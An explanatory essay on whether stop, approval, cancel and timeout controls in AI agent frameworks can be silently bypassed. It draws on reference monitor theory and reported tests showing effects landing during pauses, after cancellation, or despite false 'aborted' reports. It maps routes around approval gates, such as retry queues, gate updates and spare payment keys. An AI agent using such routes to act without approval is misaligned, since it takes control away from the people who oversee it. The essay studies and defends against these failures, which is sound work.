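# Whether an interrupt in an automated system can be silently bypassed, and why that matters for human control

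## What it means to interrupt an automated process

An interrupt is a signal that suspends a running process. Engineers built the first ones into computers in the early 1950s so that a machine could break off a calculation to handle an arithmetic fault or incoming data. More broadly, an interrupt is a point where an automated process has to wait for a person. For example, payment software waits for a second signature, and a program that installs new code on a website waits for an engineer to approve the release. The purpose of such a wait is to hold back a change in the outside world until someone with the authority to decide has done so.

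The interrupt may not hold the change back. The operator's screen can show "paused" while part of the process keeps working, possibly the part that moves the money. AI agents bring this problem into ordinary offices. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by sending e-mail or issuing refunds. An agent framework is the software around the model that schedules the steps, runs the tools and offers functions to pause, cancel or time out a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these functions in six frameworks and notes that practical guides treat them as the main safety mechanism once an agent has real tools.

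### A refund that needs a manager's approval

An online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, issues a $180 refund and e-mails the customer that the money is on its way. These steps form a pipeline, a chain in which the output of one automated step starts or feeds the next. Shop policy requires a manager to approve a refund of that size.

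Looking up the order changes nothing outside the shop's software, so the agent can repeat or abandon it freely. The refund and the e-mail are effects, meaning changes that a step makes in the outside world. Each effect has a commit point, after which the step that caused it can no longer take it back. Khan counts an effect as having happened only when it reaches that point, so preparing a refund or submitting it for approval does not yet count as a refund.

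E-mail has a clear commit point, which is the receiving server's success reply. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the technical standard for passing mail between servers, treats this reply as "a formal handoff of responsibility". The receiving server must then deliver the message or report that it failed to, and the program that sent the message can no longer withdraw it.

Refunds are messier because the commit point depends on the payment company and the payment method. Stripe's *Cancel a refund* says that a program can cancel a refund only while the refund still requires some action from the customer, and only certain payment methods ever put a refund in that state. With other methods, the tool that sent the request cannot cancel the refund through that interface. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* explains that staff can still cancel some refunds by hand from a dashboard. Checkout.com's *Can a refund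 be canceled or voided?* rules out cancelling altogether. The company may be able to reverse a refund after it clears; otherwise, the shop can charge the customer's card again. None of these remedies moves the commit point. A person has to notice the mistake first, and a new charge is a second effect that hardly undoes the first, because the customer has just read that money is coming.

### Where the word comes from

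When a device interrupts a processor, the processor finishes its current instruction, saves its place, runs a short routine called a handler, and then usually returns to the program it left. Most such interrupts are maskable, which means software can set a switch that makes the processor defer or ignore them. Operating systems routinely do this to protect code that would go wrong if interrupted partway through.

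A few events, such as corrupted memory, are too serious to mask, so designers provide non-maskable interrupts for them. RISC-V's *"Smrnmi" Extension for Resumable Non-Maskable Interrupts, Version 1.0*, part of an open specification for processors, describes an interrupt whose enable bit software can turn on but not off. The bit is still off after a reset, until start-up code has made its preparations and turns it on, and the hardware also turns it off while the handler is running. Some processors of other designs have special controls that can mask even non-maskable interrupts. "Non-maskable" therefore means only that software cannot mask the interrupt in the ordinary way. The signal can still be blocked at times, and there is no guarantee of what the handler will do once it starts.

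Agent frameworks have borrowed the word "interrupt", but their interrupts lack much of the hardware behaviour. A processor core follows one stream of instructions, so suspending the stream suspends the program. An agent framework may have several steps running at once, some of them on other companies' computers. A processor can also resume at the saved instruction. In LangGraph, an agent framework from the company LangChain, an interrupt saves the state of the run and waits indefinitely for an answer. The framework then restarts the whole interrupted step, so any code before the pause runs a second time. If that code issues the refund, the customer may be refunded twice, for a total of $360. LangChain advises developers to put effects after the pause or make them idempotent, so that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

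### Four kinds of stop

An approval pause holds a process just before an effect and waits for a yes or no. In Genkit, another framework, a tool can pause and hand its request back to the application, where a person approves or rejects it. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* lists payments and risky operations among the common uses. In the shop, the manager sees the order, the amount, and buttons to approve or reject it.

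Cancellation ends a run already under way. Suppose the manager approves the refund, then notices that the same customer had one for the same machine last week, and presses cancel. The process was stopped while it waited for approval, so the manager did not have to hurry. Now the cancellation has to take effect before the refund request reaches the payment company, and that request may already have been sent.

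A timeout occurs when a clock runs out and the software stops waiting, without anyone deciding to interrupt it. This is easy to mistake for ending the work. Programs on different machines can call each other through a system called gRPC, whose *Status Codes* warns that a caller can receive the error "deadline exceeded" even though the operation succeeded. gRPC's developers explain that the caller and the server determine success separately, so if a reply arrives after the deadline, the caller registers a failure although the server has finished the job. In the shop's case, the agent's log would show that the refund had timed out even though the $180 appeared on the customer's bank statement.

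An emergency stop is the broadest of the four. Somebody triggers it because harm is happening or about to happen, and it applies to the whole system, whatever stage each run has reached. In the shop, the manager might use it when the agent has begun refunding every order in the queue. The aim is a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm. For a factory press, cutting the power may be enough. The shop needs a more careful design, because if the stop comes after a refund has gone out but before the software has recorded it, the next morning's run will refund the same order again.

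### Asking the model, suspending the scheduler, preventing the effect

A button marked "stop" can do any of three quite different things, and people often talk as if they were one.

An interrupt can ask the model to stop. A manager types "do not issue this refund", and the software passes the sentence to the model as text. This often works. But Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, treats everything the model writes as a request and never as a decision. Joshi judges that a sentence in the prompt can change how likely a behaviour is but cannot rule it out. Khan has a small piece of evidence that points the same way. In 100 runs of one task, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 did its look-ups, then called the risky tool in 80 runs and answered without calling it in 20. Khan regards the restraint as useful but does not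 count it as a stop. Even a model that always obeyed could not guarantee that the refund would be stopped. If the refund tool has already sent its request, the model can correctly reply that it has stopped while the payment company still pays the refund.

The button can also suspend the scheduler, the part of the framework that decides which step runs next, so that no new steps start. This reliably holds back downstream steps, which can start only after the interrupted step has finished. If the refund waits for the manager and the e-mail waits for the refund, neither goes ahead.

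Models often request several tools at once, and frameworks run them in parallel to save time. A sibling is a step that runs in parallel with the interrupted step and does not wait for it. If the agent requests the refund and the e-mail together, the refund stops for approval but the e-mail goes out. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer still has a written promise of $180. *Interrupts*, in the documentation for the Strands Agents framework, states that an interrupt stops the agent's loop, but that tools running at the same time without an interrupt of their own "will execute". This design is defensible because few businesses would want every harmless look-up to wait for the approval of one refund.

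The refund itself can be the sibling branch. A developer might make "ask the manager" a separate step and mistakenly let it start alongside "issue refund" instead of before it. The scheduler then suspends the approval branch while the refund branch runs to completion. Cancellation can fail similarly. The framework marks the run as cancelled and starts nothing new, but a refund tool already running in the background still finishes. In both cases, the refund goes out even though the scheduler worked as designed.

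Preventing the effect requires a gate, a component before the commit point that can allow, hold or refuse the effect. If the payment company accepts refund requests only from the gate, and the gate forwards them only after the manager approves, neither the model's answer nor the order of the steps can release the money without that approval. The look-ups can continue while the request waits for approval.

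### Bypass, and two failures that resemble it

A bypass occurs when an effect reaches the world without passing through the gate. The bypass is silent if the system still shows the operator that work is paused or stopped while this happens. The refund that runs alongside an unanswered question is a silent bypass as long as the manager's screen shows "waiting for approval". If the screen had also shown "refund sent, 14:02", the money would still have left, but the manager could have called the payment company by 14:03.

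A payment the gate should have stopped can also pass through it. Somebody may have switched the approval rule off during a busy sale and forgotten to restore it, or the gate may have acted on a forged approval. Genkit guards against one kind of forgery. When a paused tool restarts, the software checks the request against the session's history and refuses it if anyone has altered the input. The gate may also work correctly while the manager approves the fortieth request of the afternoon without reading it. Khan distinguishes forged and careless approvals from bypass. Whoever deploys the system is responsible for making sure that a recorded approval really came from the manager, and whether the manager decides well is a question for the study of human attention and error.

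All of these failures look the same to the customer, who receives $180 that the shop meant to keep, but they need different repairs. To close a bypass, the shop has to change how the system issues refunds, because training managers won't prevent it. While the bypass is open, a refund can go out even after a manager has carefully reviewed the request and refused it, just as it can after a careless approval. Closing the bypass ensures that the manager's decision determines whether the refund goes out, but it doesn't help a tired manager decide well, which requires fewer requests or better information.

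### What an operator expects of a stop

Khan turned the ordinary expectation into four clauses, B1 to B4. In these clauses, a "gated" effect is one that the operator intends the stop to control.

| Clause | The promise | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| B1, approval | No gated effect happens between the pause and the decision | No refund goes out while the manager is thinking |
| B2, rejection | A rejected effect never happens | After a "no", the shop keeps the $180 |
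| B3, resumption | A resumed run does nothing twice | After a "yes", the customer gets one refund |
| B4, cancel or timeout | Once the caller has seen the stop, no further effect of the run lands | A refund marked "cancelled" does not turn up an hour later |

The clauses leave the emergency stop out. B4 comes closest to it, with every run in the place of one.

These four guarantees only state what must not happen, so a gate that held every refund forever would satisfy them all. Khan deliberately leaves the duty to decide eventually out of the contract. The guarantees apply equally whether a manager takes ten seconds or ten minutes to respond.

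None of the six frameworks that Khan tested kept the whole contract, but Khan concedes that no framework offers its clauses as a formal specification, and that whether a given gap is a bug or a choice is for its maintainers to say. The case for holding software to the contract rests on how vendors describe their own functions. LangChain's documentation describes pausing the execution of the graph, meaning the whole workflow, and does not limit the pause to one branch. The maintainers of one project had themselves filed the missing barrier as a defect. Not every vendor invites the stronger reading, as Strands Agents' plain statement about parallel tools shows. Still, the person who configures "require approval before issuing a refund" means that no refund happens until somebody agrees to it, which seems reasonable for someone who is not thinking about parallel branches.

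A false report of "stopped" can do more damage than having no stop button at all. A manager without a button knows that a bad refund is going out and can call the payment company, warn the accounts department, or refuse to let the agent handle refunds, but a manager who reads "stopped" has no reason to do any of this. When Joshi's own software was interrupted during a 30-second command, it immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work in all three trials. A colleague who believes that a refund failed may issue it again by hand, and a shop that trusts its button will let the agent handle larger sums than it otherwise would. A button that works nine times in ten can still be better than none, since it prevents nine bad refunds. Whether it is better depends on what people would have done about the tenth had they known it was still going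 out.

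## Theory: the conditions under which a stop cannot be bypassed

To check whether refunds can get past its stop button, a shop might press the button a hundred times and count how often refunds still go through. This would reveal common failures but could easily miss a route that the software uses once a month. Computer security researchers faced the same problem around 1970, when they had to judge whether several people could safely share one computer. They wrote down conditions that the design itself has to meet, however well it performs in tests.

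### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on the same machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that no commercial system could yet allow this safely. Designers had built controls to contain accidents and had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic. Every team of testers the panel knew of had broken in, but the panel put little trust in such tests, whatever the result. Fixing the flaws a team finds may leave others, and a team's failure to break in shows only that those testers found nothing.

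The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to use data or a device against a record of who may use what. Anderson set three conditions for it. The monitor must always be invoked, so that no program reaches the data without the check. It must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Each condition rules out a different way of losing the $180. If a nightly job sends some refunds straight to the payment company, the shop's gate is not always invoked, and the money can leave even if the gate works perfectly. If the agent can edit the file that sets the limit above which refunds need approval, the gate is not tamper-proof. Every refund still passes through it, but the agent can choose the limit. The condition about size is needed because a flaw in the gate's own code can defeat it, and nobody can rule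 out such a flaw in a program too large to examine. By that standard, the scheduler of an agent framework is a poor place for a gate, because the same code also runs the tools, saves the state and restarts failed steps.

### Every access, every time

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, including complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also calls for skepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check. If the manager approves a refund at 10:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:05, a gate that relies on the stored approval will still release the money at 10:06.

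Complete mediation is hard to confirm because it is a negative requirement, which means showing that no route around the gate has been overlooked. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that ordinary use does not reveal such routes, since ordinary users do not try improper paths. The problem is worse in automated pipelines. Software that isn't malicious may take an improper path every week, whenever a network connection drops, and the resulting refund looks like any other. The conditions of the 1970s were meant to defend against malicious users, but a program can take the same routes by accident.

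Another of the eight principles is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired the Air Force panel. A gate follows this principle if effects stop when it is missing or broken, which is called failing closed. If effects still go through, the gate fails open.

### Testing the refund gate

To apply "every access" to a real system, an analyst needs to know what to count. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, supply a definition that an analyst can work through on paper. It concerns one particular action, such as "the payment company accepts a $180 refund on this order", and not refunds in general. Call the action *a*, the gate *g*, and the set of all feasible routes to the action *R(a)*. In slightly simplified notation:

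**g is non-bypassable for a ⇔ R(a) ≠ ∅, and every route w in R(a) crosses g.**

(The full version adds that the design must claim *g* as the final checkpoint for *a*, which merely records what is under test.)

A route here is a complete list of what is needed to make the action happen: the request, the key, any approvals and any changes of settings, in a workable order and with nothing superfluous. A route crosses the gate only if the gate's check is on that list. "Feasible" means possible under a stated model, in which the analyst describes how the system is put together, lists the powers that people and programs might use, and states what to assume, such as the electricity staying on. Wu and colleagues forbid the analyst to assume anything that somebody could choose to refuse.

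*R(a)* must not be empty, because a claim about every route is trivially true when there are no routes. Suppose the shop has closed its account with the payment company. No route to a refund then exists, so "every route crosses the gate" is true of any gate, even one that checks nothing.

In a plausible first version of the shop's system, the developers put the approval check inside the agent's refund tool. They left the payment key, the secret code that the payment company requires with each request, in a settings file that three programs read: the refund tool, a retry queue, and an admin console where staff enter refunds by hand. The retry queue stores every request so that a crash cannot lose it, and resends any request not marked complete.

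| Route to the $180 refund | Key in the shared file | Key only in the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks, the manager approves, the refund goes out | Crosses the gate | Crosses the gate |
| The retry queue resends an unfinished request | Goes straight to the payment company | Must go to the gate |
| A staff member uses the admin console | Goes straight to the payment company | Must go to the gate |
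| Result for these routes | Bypassable | Non-bypassable |

With the key in the shared file, two of the three routes avoid the gate, and either alone would fail the test. The retry queue is the worse of the two because it can bypass the gate without anyone doing anything wrong. The manager refuses the refund at 14:00. The queue has no field for "refused", so it treats the request as unfinished and sends it at 14:10. The gate's log correctly shows a refusal, but the customer has the money. Wu and colleagues judge bypass route by route because a single run, like this one, can contain one attempt that the gate blocked and another that never reached it.

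To fix this, the shop gets a new key from the payment company, stores it only in the gate, and cancels the old one. (Until the old key is cancelled, any remaining copy can be used to bypass the gate.) The payment company will now reject requests sent directly by the queue or the console, so they have to submit refunds to the gate. This ensures only that the gate can check each request. The queue may still resubmit the refused request at 14:10, so the gate's own logic has to record the manager's refusal and block the request. The new design also fails closed. If the gate crashes, refunds stop, whereas in the old design the queue and the console would have kept issuing them.

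Anderson was pessimistic about repairs of this kind, and wrote that a system not designed for security from the start has "little chance" of becoming secure by retrofit. A program on a shared computer in 1972 had many ways to reach data, including through the operating system. The shop's problem is easier because its money leaves through one company's interface, which already requires a key. The shop can guard that interface without rebuilding the rest of its system, provided it knows every route by which money can leave.

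The definition does not help with that proviso. The table covers only the three routes its author thought of. If staff can also issue refunds by logging in to the payment company's website with a password, they have a fourth route that needs no key, and the gate fails again. Because a single route around a gate makes it bypassable, proving that it cannot be bypassed requires a complete list of routes, and Wu and colleagues say that their method cannot discover routes an analyst has left out. Logs do not settle the matter either, because a refund with no matching approval on file may have gone around the gate, or the gate may have approved it and failed to write the record.

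### Who can cause the refund

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate a further difficulty with a user named O'Hara and a file called X. Finding out whether O'Hara could ever read X requires checking more than the list of people who may read it, because O'Hara might be able to change that list. If not, O'Hara might be able to change the list of people who may change it, and so on.

Wu and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They first sort the parts of a system into trust domains, where a domain is everything that falls under the same control: the same administrators, the same update mechanism, the same keys. For each route *w* they note the set of domains whose cooperation the route needs, *Req(w)*. A group of domains *X* can then cause the action if it contains everything that some route needs:

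**X can cause a ⇔ there is a feasible route w with Req(w) ⊆ X.**

The useful output is the list of the smallest such groups. Updates, password recovery, emergency overrides and off-switches all count as possible steps on a route. The worked example is a device that produces digital signatures. One party issues commands, another controls the final check and the ordinary signing function, and in normal operation a signature requires both. A third party installs updates and can run the device in a maintenance mode that signs without the check. The smallest groups are therefore {commands, check} and {updates}, so the party that installs updates can produce a signature alone, even though it has no role in the normal workflow.

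The same exercise shows that the repaired refund system can still be bypassed. The normal route needs the agent's team, the manager and the gate team. But the gate team alone can install a version that skips the manager's approval, and the owner of the shop's payment account can create a new key and send a refund with it. The smallest groups are therefore {gate team} and {account owner}. The normal route is not listed separately because it already includes the gate team.

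The two powers weaken the earlier result in different ways. The owner's new key opens a route around the gate, so the gate is bypassable once the analyst counts that power. The shop can require two people to create a key, or it can trust the owner and write that assumption down. After the gate team's update, every refund still passes through the gate, so the gate remains non-bypassable by the definition, even though the manager's approval has become worthless.

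Wu and colleagues address this by adding independence conditions, which test whether a party the gate is meant to limit, such as the agent's team, could get its way alone. That party must not be able to change the gate's rules (for instance, by raising the limit for automatic refunds), switch the gate off, supply by itself all the evidence the gate requires for approval, or go around the gate. A gate that releases money whenever a request carries the words "approved by manager" fails the third condition if the agent's software fills in those words. The tamper-proof condition of 1972 was meant to prevent the first two failures. The third is subtler, because a gate can be intact, correct and always invoked, and still accept whatever evidence it receives.

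By this count, some controls are also weaker than they look on an organisation chart. In one of the paper's comparisons, a payment needs two approvals out of three. If one help desk can reset all three approvers' passwords, the three people form a single domain, and whoever controls the help desk can produce both approvals. In another, an AI agent for finance has four software components, including a policy service and a gate. If one administrator controls all four, that administrator can post a transfer alone. Putting the gate and its updates under separate control raises the number of domains needed to two, even though there are still four components. These cases are constructed and don't show how common either arrangement is in real companies.

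It can still be acceptable for somebody to hold the power alone, since someone has to be able to repair a gate at three in the morning. The shop learns from the analysis only who holds that power, and whether the holder is the same person or software that the gate is meant to restrain.

Control over records also affects whether a bypass stays silent. Wu and colleagues ask whether a group that can cause the action can also suppress every contrary record and declare its own version official. If it can, nobody may ever learn of the refund from the shop's systems.

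The paper's main case study is a real product made by Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which employs all three authors and paid for the research. The device signs data with a protected key. In the paper's model, a normal signature needs five separately controlled domains, but a route that changes whom the device trusts needs only three. That route weakens the gate without bypassing it, because it still passes through the component that company documents describe as the final check, and the computer that issues the commands still cannot produce a signature alone. The central question is whether every route crosses the final check. Wu and colleagues cannot answer it for devices in actual use, because they could not establish who controls updates, repair access, recovery and the manufacturer's own powers.

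Outsiders cannot check the analysis because the source code and design documents are not public. Still, employees have little reason to publish an inconclusive verdict on their employer's main selling point, so the admission is easier to believe than a clean pass. It also shows how difficult the task is, since these employees had the firmware and the design documents and still could not complete the list of routes. A company that rents its agent framework, payment service and servers from three different companies knows far less about the routes in its own system.

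### What a gate can enforce, and the decision that never comes

Even if every refund at the shop must pass through a gate that nobody can tamper with, the gate can enforce only some rules. The computer scientist Fred Schneider established this limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which studies monitors that watch a program run and halt it when it is about to break a rule.

A monitor of this kind sees what has happened so far and cannot see the future. So it can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up at some definite moment, after which nothing can put it right. Write σ for a complete run of the program, possibly an endless one, and *P* for the set of runs that obey the rule. The requirement is:

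**If σ is not in P, then some finite beginning of σ has no continuation that is in P.**

Computer scientists call rules of this form safety properties, meaning roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. The bad thing need not involve physical danger.

The rule "no refund before a decision" has the required form. If the agent pauses at 13:00 and the money leaves at 13:04 without a decision, the rule is broken at 13:04, and a manager's approval at 13:10 does not change that. The monitor can therefore act just before the refund goes out. "The manager will eventually decide" is a different kind of rule, called a liveness property. However long the manager takes, a decision may still come, so the rule is never irreparably broken and the monitor never has grounds to step in. Halting the program would not help anyway, because it does not make the manager decide.

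Schneider's monitors stop the whole program, whereas a gate holds back one effect and lets the rest continue. Khan therefore places the gate in a wider family of monitors, associated with the computer scientist Jay Ligatti, that can suppress individual actions. The difficulty with the manager remains, because software can hold a refund, drop it or send a message of its own, but it cannot supply the judgement that the shop wanted from a person.

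A rule with a deadline, such as "The manager will decide within 30 minutes," can fail at a definite moment, and a program with a clock will detect the failure. But the program can do nothing more unless it also has a rule about what silence means. Khan describes a small separate program, a watchdog, that sends the gate an ordinary rejection when time runs out. An approval at minute 31 then comes too late, and the shop would have to submit the refund as a new request. Khan's proof of the gate's safety already allows for approvals and rejections arriving at any moment, so the watchdog requires no new proof. If the watchdog crashes, the refund stays on hold.

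Treating silence as a refusal protects the shop's money, but the customer with the broken coffee machine, who may be owed $180, gets nothing because the manager was at lunch. Treating silence as consent would keep refunds moving, but the approval step would then be only a 30-minute delay during which the manager can object. For some actions, both defaults can do harm. If the held step is an order for medicine that a clinic is about to run out of, refusing it by default also hurts people. The clinic needs a second approver and a rota, though no gate can guarantee that the people on the rota will answer.

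### When several branches run at once

So far we have assumed that the gate can hold an effect while other work continues. This is the hard part in agent frameworks, because the gate often sits inside one of several parallel branches. Khan gives a short argument about what any such design must do.

Take a step in which the agent requests the refund and the e-mail together, and suppose that the manager means to control both. The argument rests on two assumptions:

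- **A1.** Branches of one step can run at the same time, and the effects of each branch can reach their commit points independently.
- **A2.** An approval gate suspends only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the step has returned control to the software that called it, which can then pass on the manager's decision.

Khan concludes that at least one of three things must then be true: effects in the other branches wait until the gate receives an answer (serialisation), some effect in another branch happens during the pause (a leak), or a component outside the step's own schedule must admit each effect before it can happen (mediated admission).

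The proof starts from A2, by which the refund branch is waiting for an answer that cannot arrive while the step still has control. By A1, the e-mail branch is free to proceed in the meantime, so the e-mail can reach the mail server before the manager has answered. If nothing in the design makes the e-mail wait for the decision, it goes out during the pause, which is a leak. If something does, it must be either the step's own scheduler or a component that is not subject to that scheduler. In the first case, branches with effects queue behind the gate and no longer run in parallel. In the second, the component holds the e-mail and releases it only on a decision, which is mediated admission.

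A practical consequence of A2 is that the manager cannot close the gap by responding quickly. If the e-mail left before the question reached the screen, clicking "reject" even a tenth of a second after the question appears is too late. A slow mail server might happen to hold the message until after the decision, but the manager cannot rely on that as a control.

Serialisation is a reasonable choice, and probably the right one for a shop that handles thirty refunds a day. Only effects have to queue, but an e-mail, a shipping label and a stock update may all wait ten minutes for one manager. A designer who finds that too slow has to either give each effect its own admission check or accept that some effects may bypass the stop.

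The weakest step in the proof is the claim that a delay imposed by the scheduler holds up every branch with effects. A more selective scheduler might hold the e-mail and let the stock update through. To do that, it would need to track which effects require approval and whether approval has been given, which is the job of an admission component. Khan allows for this, since the framework can include an admission component. The distinction between serialisation and admission is therefore partly a matter of definition, unlike the distinction between either of them and a leak, which is the one the manager cares about.

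The argument also leaves a good deal unproved. Khan offers it as a map of the possible designs under A1 and A2, and no computer has checked the proof. A framework that runs its tools strictly one after another falls outside A1, so the argument does not apply to it. The argument does not establish that any product leaks. That requires tests, and Khan's found leaks in every framework that had an approval gate to examine. Mediated admission works only if every effect goes to the component for admission. A retry queue with its own copy of the payment key bypasses it, just as it bypassed the shop's first gate.

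The argument requires the admission component to sit outside the schedule of the step, but not outside the framework. A framework's developers could build one into their own product, at the point where tools are about to act. Khan prefers an external component because a company that runs several frameworks can install one gate for all of them, without waiting for each developer to release a fix and maintain it in later versions. These practical reasons are sensible, but Khan has also built such a gate and is not a neutral judge of where one belongs. With an external gate, the shop must also run another service on which every refund depends. The conditions from the 1970s apply wherever the component sits. Meeting them means showing that the framework's other code cannot alter or bypass an internal component, or taking the payment key away from everything except an external one.

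## Tests of the pause, cancel and timeout functions in AI agent software

Khan's tests of six open-source agent frameworks, published in July 2026, use no AI model. The framework handles pausing, cancelling and timing out, and a model would only have made the results vary from run to run. Each test, or probe, is a very small workflow built from ordinary functions. One function stands in for the action that has an effect, and it writes a line to a log at its commit point. If that line appears while the framework is waiting for an answer, the action took effect during the pause. Khan set the condition for failure before running each probe, so every result is a yes or no.

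The six frameworks cover four ways of deciding what runs next. LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LangGraph.js, work in rounds, running every step that is ready before working out the next round. In LlamaIndex Workflows, a step starts when an event of the right kind arrives. Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages along connections, and one message can start several steps. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a model's reply can contain several tool requests, and Khan wrote the reply by hand for this framework. CrewAI, which organises agents into teams with roles and tasks, has no approval step before a tool runs and only asks a person for feedback afterwards, so Khan tested only its cancellation and timeout.

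Some results depend on how the developer wrote the tool. A blocking tool occupies a thread, a separate line of work inside the program, until it finishes. An asynchronous tool returns control to the program whenever it has to wait, and the program can cancel it at those points.

| Framework and version | Parallel effect lands during the pause | Resuming repeats an effect | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a reported timeout |
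|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Blocking tool yes, asynchronous tool no | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Blocking tool yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Blocking tool yes, asynchronous tool no | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Blocking tool yes, asynchronous tool no | No; refuses time limits on blocking tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | No, but only because the report comes after the effect |
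| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even for an asynchronous tool | Yes |

Every result came out the same in at least three separate computing environments.

### Effects that land during the pause

To test the approval pause, Khan put an approval gate and an action with an effect side by side in one step. In all five frameworks that have such a gate, the action took effect while the run was waiting for approval. Khan then rejected the request, but this changed nothing because the effect had already happened.

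As the argument about parallel branches predicts, a faster manager would not have helped. In every failing run, the effect landed before the framework had returned control to any program that could pass on a decision. Khan also varied the length of the pause on LangGraph from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each of five settings, and the effect landed in all 100. A line in a log is only a stand-in for a real effect, so Khan built one more version in which the tool sent an actual web request to a local server. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection. (That interval is simply the delay that Khan had written into the script.)

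The five failures out of five are not five independent pieces of evidence, because LangGraph and LangGraph.js share a design. All four designs have the same fault, but Khan does not establish whether their developers made the same choice or ran into the same limits of Python and JavaScript.

### A thousand random workflows

A hand-built probe can prove that a failure exists, but its builder chose the arrangement that fails. To find out which arrangements fail more generally, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, arranged as a tree so that no step had to wait for more than one other. One step, placed at random, was the approval gate. One to three steps had effects, and the rest only read data. Before running the workflows, Khan classified every effect by its position relative to the gate.

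| Position of the effect | Landed during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Downstream of the gate | 0 of 363 |

When LangGraph reaches an interrupt, other steps in the same round can still run, but LangGraph does not start another round. The interrupt therefore holds back everything downstream, as well as any action that a parallel branch has not yet reached.

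This makes the leak easy to create or remove by accident. Suppose the shop's workflow looks up the order and then splits into two branches. One asks the manager and then issues the refund, and the other e-mails the customer. The e-mail step runs in the same round as the question, so the e-mail goes out before the manager answers. A developer who wants a better e-mail then adds a separate drafting step before the sending step. Drafting now runs in the same round as the question, and sending moves to the next round, which does not start until the manager has answered. This closes the leak, though the developer did not intend it. If a colleague later merges the two steps to save time, the leak comes back, even though the approval settings have not changed.

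Holding the e-mail during the pause does not put it under the manager's control. The test counted only actions that took effect before the manager decided. After the manager answers, the next round begins, and the e-mail may go out even if the answer was no, because nothing in its branch depends on the answer.

Whether the bypass is silent depends on the application. LangGraph sends the application a signal that the run has paused for input. An approval screen built on that signal alone would show "waiting" even after the e-mail was sent. The manager learns what the other branches have done only if the developer displays it.

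Khan's test of a thousand workflows found no exceptions to LangGraph's fixed scheduling rule among small trees with a single gate. The figure of 577 out of 577 does not estimate how often real workflows leak, because Khan's generator set how many effects would sit beside a gate. The test did not cover workflows whose branches rejoin, or other frameworks, for which Khan ran only small probes. Running random workflows on an event system or on a model's list of tool calls would have required Khan to write extra scheduling code, so the results would have partly depended on that code.

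### Resumed steps that repeat an effect

In the next probe, a single step performed an effect and then asked for approval. Khan approved, let the run continue and counted how many times the effect was performed. LangGraph and LangGraph.js performed it twice, because they restart the interrupted step from its beginning. The other three frameworks with a gate performed it once. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks keep the results of completed work along with the information needed to resume, and LlamaIndex restores a record of the steps it has finished. Microsoft's framework still performed the effect only once when a new process loaded the saved run.

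In all 1,000 random workflows, LangGraph reran the step containing the gate, while each effect in another completed step happened exactly once. The danger of repetition is therefore confined to code that comes before the gate's question in the same step.

LangChain advises developers to put effects after the interrupt and, where possible, in separate steps. The two pieces of advice need to go together. Suppose the shop also sends the customer a voucher as an apology. If the voucher step comes after the gate, it waits for the manager and does not repeat when the run resumes. Placing it beside the gate also prevents the repeat, but the step then runs during the pause, before the manager has decided.

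Placing an action after the approval pause does not prevent every repetition. LangChain warns that if a step fails after performing the action but before finishing, a retry can repeat the action. It therefore recommends having the outside system discard duplicates. It also advises rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, since a manager may otherwise approve a refund based on the previous day's figures.

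### Cancelled tools that finish anyway

To test cancellation, Khan starts a run, cancels it while a tool is working, and checks whether the tool's effect still occurs after the caller has seen the cancellation. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on its own thread finished its work despite the cancellation. LlamaIndex's own cancel function raises an error inside the workflow but does not reach the tool's thread.

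The same tool written asynchronously stopped cleanly in LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In LangGraph.js, even the asynchronous version kept running and took effect after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation, because JavaScript cannot interrupt such work once it has begun.

A developer can therefore break a cancel button without changing the button's own code. Replacing an asynchronous e-mail library with a blocking one may look like a small internal change. The tool still sends the same messages and the button still shows that the run has ended, but the message now goes out after the user cancels. Testing the button only once, when the shop first installs the agent, would not catch this.

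A similar failure occurred in Joshi's own program, Crewroom, which lets a model run commands on a person's computer. In all three of Joshi's trials, the tester pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for stopping a program, four seconds into a 30-second command. The command was reported as aborted but kept running.

Crewroom stayed open until the command had finished, then exited with code 0, which conventionally means success. A person reading the result would wrongly think that the command had been cut short. Another program that had started Crewroom and checked only its exit code would conclude that the run had gone normally, and would not learn that anyone had asked for a stop.

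The stop partly worked. Crewroom sent no further requests to the model, and in the one run where the tester interrupted the model's reply instead of a command, everything ended immediately. Killing Crewroom outright was more effective than asking it to stop, because it also ended the command in all three runs. When the session resumed, the software reported to the model that the outcome was unknown. This message is more accurate than "aborted" and prompts the model to check before trying again.

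Joshi built Crewroom and also ran and scored the tests, which used a scripted stand-in for the model and a mode without a chat window. The program is private, so nobody else can repeat the tests. Three consistent runs are good evidence that the fault existed in that version, but they don't show how common it is elsewhere. A broader check of Joshi's runs without a chat window found that in 15 of 88, processes started by tools were still running one second after Crewroom had closed. Joshi did not measure how much longer they ran.
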